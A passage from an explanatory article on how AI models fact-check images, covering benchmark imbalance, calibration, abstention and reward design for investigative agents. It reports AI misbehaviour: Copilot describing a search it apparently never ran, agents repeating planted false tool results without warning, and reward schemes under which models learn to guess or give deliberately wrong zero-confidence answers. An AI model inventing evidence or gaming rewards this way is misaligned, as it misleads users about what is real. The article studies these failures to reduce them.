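Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks that Rothermel and colleagues collected concerned claims that were sound as presented, so they had an AI model write corrected versions of false claims to balance their benchmark. In the AVerImaTeC test set, 78% of the claims are refuted. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), whose system came third in the competition, warn in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that this imbalance makes its score "a problematic metric for systems used in the wild".

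The EviLens test set is 75% refuted. Suppose an assistant is perfectly calibrated on it, so that 80% of the images it calls "80% likely to be refuted" really are. Odds of 4 to 1 sound impressive, but the odds were already 3 to 1 before anyone looked at the image. The evidence contributed a likelihood ratio of only 4/3. Now take the assistant to a feed where 20% of items are false, and the prior odds are 1 to 4:

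1/4 × 4/3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

Evidence that supports a verdict of "80% refuted" in the test supports "probably fine" in the feed. An assistant that learned its confidence from the test would still report 80% in the feed, and would wrongly flag three pictures for every one it flagged correctly.

Verdicts without probabilities have the same problem, as Claude Fable 5's verdicts on portraits did. When GPT-5.5 investigated, about 93% of its "refuted" verdicts in the test set were correct, but at the same error rates only about 53% would be correct in the feed. Its balanced accuracy would be 78% in both places, because that measure doesn't depend on the mix of true and false items. Both calculations assume that false items are as easy to recognise in the feed as in the benchmark, which may well be wrong.

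### Does anyone measure calibration?

Hardly any work on fact-checking pictures measures calibration. *R2VC* (2026) reports the Brier score and calibration error of its own fact-checking system, but lists both as "not reported" for the earlier systems it compares itself with. Biswas measured the calibration of face-swap detectors, but an assistant's final verdict also depends on its searches and how it weighs the results.

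VeriTaS comes closest. If a rating from −1 to +1 is rescaled to a probability, its squared error is four times a Brier score, so Claude Opus 4.6's squared error of 0.183 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.046. Always answering "not enough information" would give the familiar Brier score of 0.25. Rothermel and colleagues consider an error of 0.1 or less good enough for automated fact-checking, and no model reached that threshold.

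In their results, the model that ranked higher also depended on the choice of score. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash put 81% of claims in the right category out of three, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude had the lower squared error, 0.45 against 0.63, which suggests that its verdicts were more cautious, while Gemini's were more confident and sometimes badly wrong. Gemini did better on the plain distance, the measure that rewards exaggeration.

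The evidence on abstention is limited but mostly discouraging. In an early test from 2024, *Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Real-World Fact-Checking*, GPT-4V answered "true" or "false" for 316 of 400 claims with images and was right about 81% of those. That gives one point on the curve described above, with 79% of claims answered and 19% of those answers wrong. More recent systems do poorly on cases that fact-checkers left open. The winner of the AVerImaTeC competition scored zero on the claims labelled "not enough evidence", although there were only about 21 of them. On RW-Post, giving GPT-4o-mini the evidence lowered the share of unproven claims it recognised from 49% to 31%, apparently because having something to cite made it more willing to call a claim true or false.

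Tests outside fact-checking suggest that this is a general weakness. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that models almost never declined to answer unanswerable questions about images and documents unless the prompt encouraged them to. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested people and models on images, sound and text that contradict one another. When the conflict was complete, people declined to answer about 98% of the time, while no model did so more than 82% of the time. The models also declined too often when the evidence was good enough, so making them more cautious wouldn't fix the problem.

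Stated confidence has similar problems in text. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that it was systematically too high, with a calibration error of 23.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models how confident they were in their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score, 0.103, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

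The newest models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than declining to answer, among the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. None of these questions involved judging suspicious images, but a model with a rate of 50% or more seems likely to guess about images too.

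### A test closer to real use

A better test would begin with the mistakes that assistants and newsrooms have actually made.

| Items | What a good assistant does | Mistake the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic photographs with blur, compression or portrait mode, including some that detectors have flagged | Accepts them, or leans that way | Trusting a false positive |
| A real picture and an altered copy, shown separately | Gets both right | Giving every picture the same answer |
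| Old footage with a new caption | Calls the footage authentic and the caption false | Answering only the origin question |
| Pictures an hour old, half of them AI-made | Abstains unless it has other evidence | Treating an empty search as proof of a fake |
| AI pictures that several agencies took from one supplier | Counts one source | Counting copies as confirmations |

Testers need to take the most care with authentic photographs, because benchmarks built from fact-checks contain so few. *MERIT* (2025), a system that checks news images against the web, wrongly flagged 34% of real news items in one test. It rejected an article about a beached whale because it couldn't confirm from the picture the place named in the headline. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant's false-positive rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 authentic photographs with no false flags (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even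 with no false flags, NewsGuard's 15 authentic photographs could not rule out a rate of 18%.

The assistant should give separate probabilities for its judgments about the item's origin, its caption and the event it is said to show, and be free to abstain on any of them. Testers can then compute a Brier score for each judgment and plot the error rate against the share of questions answered. They should also weight the test items to match the mix people ask about. If half the test pictures are AI-made but only 12% of those in real use are, each AI picture gets a weight of 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24 and each of the others gets 0.88 / 0.5 = 1.76. To check whether the assistant's reasons support its verdicts, two people should independently mark a sample of the answers.

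Ullrich and Drchal found that Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims or graphic images. To test how an assistant handles failed searches, evaluators should run the same item twice, once with a working search tool and once with a tool that returns an error. When the tool returns an error, the assistant should report that the search failed and base its probability on the remaining evidence. Comparing the assistant's account with the log of tool calls would also catch an invented search like Copilot's.

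Testers can check how an assistant handles laundered sources in the same way, using saved web pages to avoid planting fakes online. They first show it one page with a SalamPix picture, then five pages from different outlets that all carry the same credit. The probability it gives that the picture is authentic should hardly change. They then show it an authentic picture, followed by a second photographer's view of the same scene, which should change the probability a great deal. An assistant is equally badly calibrated if it ignores both additions or believes both.

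## Training an assistant to investigate and to state its confidence

Tests like these can show that an assistant counts five copies of a picture as five sources, but correcting this mistake usually takes training. *EviScene* describes in detail how its team taught a small model to investigate images. The team didn't train the model to state its confidence, and the methods for doing that come from other fields.

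### Learning to investigate

At each turn, the *EviScene* agent writes a short note on what the last result established, what is still open and what to do next, then calls one tool. The software runs the tool and adds the result to a history that the model reads before its next turn. The investigation ends when the model stops it or has used 24 actions, including at most 16 text searches and two reverse image searches. The model then writes a report that gives a verdict and cites the results behind it.

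Training began with examples from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which investigated the training images with the same tools and had up to three attempts at each. An AI auditor reviewed the attempts, and the team kept an attempt only if its observations supported its report. This produced 4,872 investigations from 8,647 training images, so the larger model apparently produced no acceptable investigation for about 44% of the images, presumably the harder ones.

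The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then learned to reproduce the 4,872 investigations token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Training minimises this sum over all tokens:

loss = −Σ weight × log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Tokens in tool calls and the final report have a weight of 2 in the training loss, and those in the reasoning notes have a weight of 1. Instructions and tool results have a weight of 0, so the model reads them but isn't trained to write them. That seems wise, because training a model to predict search results would train it to invent them.

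In the second stage, self-distillation, the model learns from its own mistakes:

1. The team freezes a copy of the model and has it investigate images.
2. Gemini 3.7 Flash reads a failed investigation and looks for the earliest mistake from which the model could have recovered.
3. Gemini writes a short hint about procedure, without giving away the answer or an exact search query.
4. The frozen copy continues from that point with the hint in view.
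5. Gemini accepts the continuation only if it corrects the mistake and ends in a correct verdict that the observations support.
6. The model learns to make the corrected decision without the hint, by matching the probabilities that the frozen copy gave to each token.

Suppose the model is given a picture of a museum's opening ceremony, finds a page about the museum's construction and accepts it as support. A suitable hint would be to check whether the page describes the same stage of the project. The team also included decisions from successful investigations so that the model would keep doing what it already did well.

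### Unlearning a habit of calling things false

| Qwen3.5-9B agent | Refuted images recognised | Supported images recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.5% | 51.2% | 72.3% |
| After fine-tuning on the examples | 81.2% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| After both stages | 78.0% | 80.1% | 79.1% |

The untrained agent recognised nearly all the refuted images partly because it rejected so many images, including almost half the supported ones. Frequent rejection helps on the EviLens test, where three quarters of the images are refuted, so training lowered the agent's accuracy there from about 83% to about 79%. With the same error rates in a feed where only 20% of items are false, the untrained agent would be right about 60% of the time and the trained one about 80%. Training also doubled the likelihood ratio of a "refuted" verdict, from 1.9 to 3.9.

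The larger model that supplied the examples showed the same bias, recognising 93% of refuted images but only 51% of supported ones. The small model probably avoided this bias because the auditor had discarded the investigations that wrongly rejected a supported image. Careful selection of examples may therefore matter more than the skill of the model that produces them.

Self-distillation raised balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points and the share of correct and supported verdicts from 50.5% to 52.3%. With 1,527 test images, gains that small could be due to chance.

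Some of this discipline doesn't require training. The agent that Chen and colleagues built for WorldFact-Bench keeps a table of the facts it is checking and marks each one as unverified, supported, contradicted or ambiguous. It can't mark a fact as contradicted just because evidence is missing. Without the table, the share of pairs it judged correctly fell from 18.5% to 11.9%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from tossing a coin, so the agent is unreliable even with the table.

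### Why rewarding the right label teaches guessing

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries the task itself, and training makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

Under that reward, a guess that has probability p of being right earns p on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should always guess. On a collection like EviLens, it could average 0.75 per image by always answering "refuted" without running a search. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it, and the model isn't penalized for making up a search.

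Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose adding a Brier term:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states p, the average reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

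The model gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right, because p² rises with p. It loses by misstating how likely the answer is to be right.

The Brier term isn't enough without the reward for correctness. Asked where a photograph was taken, a model could answer "on the Moon" with 0% confidence and earn a perfect Brier reward of 0. Answering "Tehran" with an honest 70% confidence would earn −0.21 on average. With the correctness reward included, the Tehran answer averages 0.49, while the Moon answer still earns 0.

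Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
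| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The Brier term removed nearly all the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On unfamiliar datasets, the Brier-trained model's error was still 21 points, which is the more relevant figure for viral media because new events and new image generators keep appearing.

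### Later rewards, and the effect of search

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that combining the two terms is safe only if the Brier term has a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 2, an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving that instead. In the paper's experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards learned to do this on some questions.

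*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that web search makes overconfidence worse. On questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools, its average confidence on one dataset rose from 88% without search to 95% after it was trained to search, and on another from 86% to 97%. Running code reduced overconfidence on maths problems, probably because a program gives definite feedback while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. Reverse image search is more like web search in this respect, so teaching an assistant to investigate could make it more overconfident unless the training also rewards calibration.

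Researchers tried the Brier reward on search agents, along with a version that always gives at least 1 for a correct answer and never more than 0 for a wrong one. Calibration error fell by up to 68% in relative terms, and the improvement carried over from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search. Their reward has separate weights for right and wrong answers, and stating its true confidence maximizes a model's expected reward only if the weights are equal. If the penalty for wrong answers has twice the weight, a model that is 80% confident gets the highest expected reward by stating about 67%.

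Other papers have extended the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a diagnostic agent's confidence as a bet on its answer. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is probably the closest to media verification. It trains the stated confidence of models that answer questions about images, some of which are deliberately degraded.

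Nobody seems to have published a test of such a reward on media verification. *MARE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a deepfake detector that explains its verdicts. Its rewards cover the label, the format, the explanation and the region of the face the detector points to, but not stated confidence. The question-answering results are promising enough to justify trying a confidence reward on media verification, but they don't show that it would work.

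### Checking the report against the tool log

A calibration reward still doesn't penalise an assistant for inventing a search, but a tool log makes the invention easy to catch. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests only whether an assistant's final report is honest about a tool call that has already failed. For example, an assistant whose browser timed out should not write "I verified the page".

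The same check can run during training. The assistant must cite a log entry for each thing it reports doing or finding. A program can confirm that the entry exists and that the call succeeded, and a second model or a person can judge whether the result supports the statement. Copilot's "John Smith" report would have failed the program's check if its log did not contain the searches it described. *EviScene* works similarly. Failed calls stay in the history marked as failures, the final report may cite only successful observations, and the auditor of the training examples treats an invented source as a major fault. The reference system of Xu and colleagues also gives each piece of evidence an identifier and a web address, so a reader can follow the citation.

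These checks confirm only that a tool returned a given result. The result may be false, and an assistant could run a pointless search just to have something to cite.

### When tools are wrong or disagree

Agents often accept false tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer. On average, the models repeated the wrong answer 68% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without search, they switched to the wrong answer 56% of the time. Across the search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result warned the user. Some models' reasoning included doubts about the result, or even the correct value, but their answers still gave the false one.

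The test is somewhat harsh because the researchers altered the search results, so another search was unlikely to help, and because trusting the web over memory is often sensible when facts change. It is harder to excuse how little the source mattered. When told to consider source labels, six models adopted 72.2% of false results labelled Reuters and 71.1% of those labelled X.

Training did little to reduce the adoption of false results. Yang and colleagues tried fine-tuning on examples of resisting false results, rewarding correct answers, and training on pairs of good and bad responses. The most effective version lowered adoption by 4.7 percentage points, and several versions raised it. An instruction to verify conflicting results lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% without reducing accuracy when the results were correct.

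An assistant can probably learn to report that a search crashed much more easily than to notice that a working search returned something false. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites an earlier project, PALADIN, in which training on examples with execution errors raised the recovery rate from 24% to 90%. For the harder problem of detecting false results, *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) suggests a useful exercise. It corrupts a tool's output but leaves the underlying data intact, so an agent that checks can find the truth.

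A detector's score can mislead an assistant in the same way. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) gave a fact-checking agent a deepfake detector's verdict and confidence as extra evidence. The agent's F1 score (1 is perfect) fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on one benchmark and from 0.55 to 0.51 on another. Most of the false claims in the first benchmark had misleading text rather than altered pictures, so the detector often labelled the pictures in false posts "real". The agent treated that verdict on a picture's origin as evidence about the caption.

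Combining detectors doesn't solve this. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors, each built for particular kinds of manipulation, on 100 authentic and 100 manipulated images unlike those in the detectors' training data. The table compares a fixed rule for combining the detectors' scores with AI judges that had information about what each detector was for.

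| How the scores were combined | Authentic images cleared | Manipulated images caught | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 7% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 as judge | 47% | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 82% | 86% | 4.8 |

A separate AI auditor first discarded irrelevant results, such as a face-swap score for a picture without a face. The auditor helped, but replacing the judge with a stronger model helped more. Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing when to trust a detector.

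*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a stricter design for investigating cyberattacks. In its first count, the agent ignores the confidence each tool reports, because a compromised tool can report anything. When the tools' results conflict, the agent checks the case against evidence that none of the tools can influence. For a viral video, a second person's footage could serve the same purpose.

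### One training case

In an invented case, an assistant is asked whether AI made a video, posted an hour ago, that seems to show a crane collapsing in a port. A detector scores it 0.97. A reverse image search returns an error. A text search finds a second video that shows the same collapse from the other side, filmed from a ship across the harbour.

With a 10% prior, the suggested cap of 10 for detectors, a ratio of 1 for the failed search and the illustrative 1/100 for independent footage, the odds that AI made the video are:

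1/9 × 10 × 1 × 1/100 = 1/90, or a probability of about 1%

A good answer would be:

> The video is very probably authentic (99%). Someone on another ship filmed the same collapse from the opposite side (observation 3). A detector flagged the video (observation 1), but the second recording is much stronger evidence. The reverse image search failed (observation 2), so I have not checked for earlier copies.

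A poor answer would be:

> This video is AI-generated (97%). A detector gave it a score of 97%, and a thorough reverse image search found no record of the event.

The assistant's reward could be the formula from Damani and colleagues, minus an arbitrary 0.5 for a false statement about what a tool did.

| Answer | Reward if authentic | Reward if AI-made | Average at a 1/90 chance of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
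| Good answer | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| Authentic, 60%, with an honest account | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.83 |
| Authentic, 99%, but says the image search confirmed it | 0.50 | −1.48 | 0.48 |
| Poor answer | −1.44 | 0.50 | −1.42 |

The penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so an assistant still does best by stating its confidence honestly. But it could avoid the penalty by writing almost nothing about its evidence. The reward should therefore also credit reasons that would establish the verdict, which EviLens measures.

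The training set should include variations on this case. Without the second video, the probability that AI made the first one is about 53%, and the assistant should call it unverified. If the second video is only a mirrored copy of the first, the probability is still about 53%. An assistant that has learned only that other footage outweighs a detector score would get the mirrored copy wrong.

### Exploits, costs and wrong labels

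Training an assistant to rank some kinds of evidence above others could show attackers what to fake. If second recordings outweigh detectors, someone will generate a second recording, or get an obscure site to vouch for the first. This risk is serious because agents in Yang and colleagues' study accepted most planted answers, and training barely helped. But relying on detectors would be worse, since they are even easier to fool. The assistant should learn to give footage a strong ratio only after checking who filmed it and whether it is really a different recording, and training should include planted corroboration.

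Investigations also take time and money, and they raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on EviLens by only about 2 points. The reward can account for this with a penalty for each action. If the penalty is 0.01, a full 24-action investigation lowers the reward by 0.24. Raising the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 90% increases the average reward before the penalty from 0.49 to 0.81, a gain of 0.32, so the full investigation is worthwhile. Raising it from 90% to 92% adds only about 0.04, enough to justify three actions. Training can also make the assistant cheaper to run, since the trained 9B agent did better than the untrained 397B one with the same limit on actions.

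Fact-checkers supply many of the labels, and they can be wrong. Random errors do limited damage. If 5% of labels are wrong, an assistant that is right 99% of the time appears to be right about 94% of the time, and it learns to state 94% confidence. Systematic errors are worse, because the assistant learns to repeat them with confidence.

A label can also be correct but too coarse. Xu and colleagues merged the Snopes ratings "fake" and "miscaptioned" into a single category, "false". That is reasonable for judging whole posts, but an assistant trained on those labels to judge pictures would learn to group the authentic footage of the Tianjin explosion with AI-made images. Training data needs separate labels for origin, caption and event, and a label should stay blank where the fact-checkers didn't settle the question.
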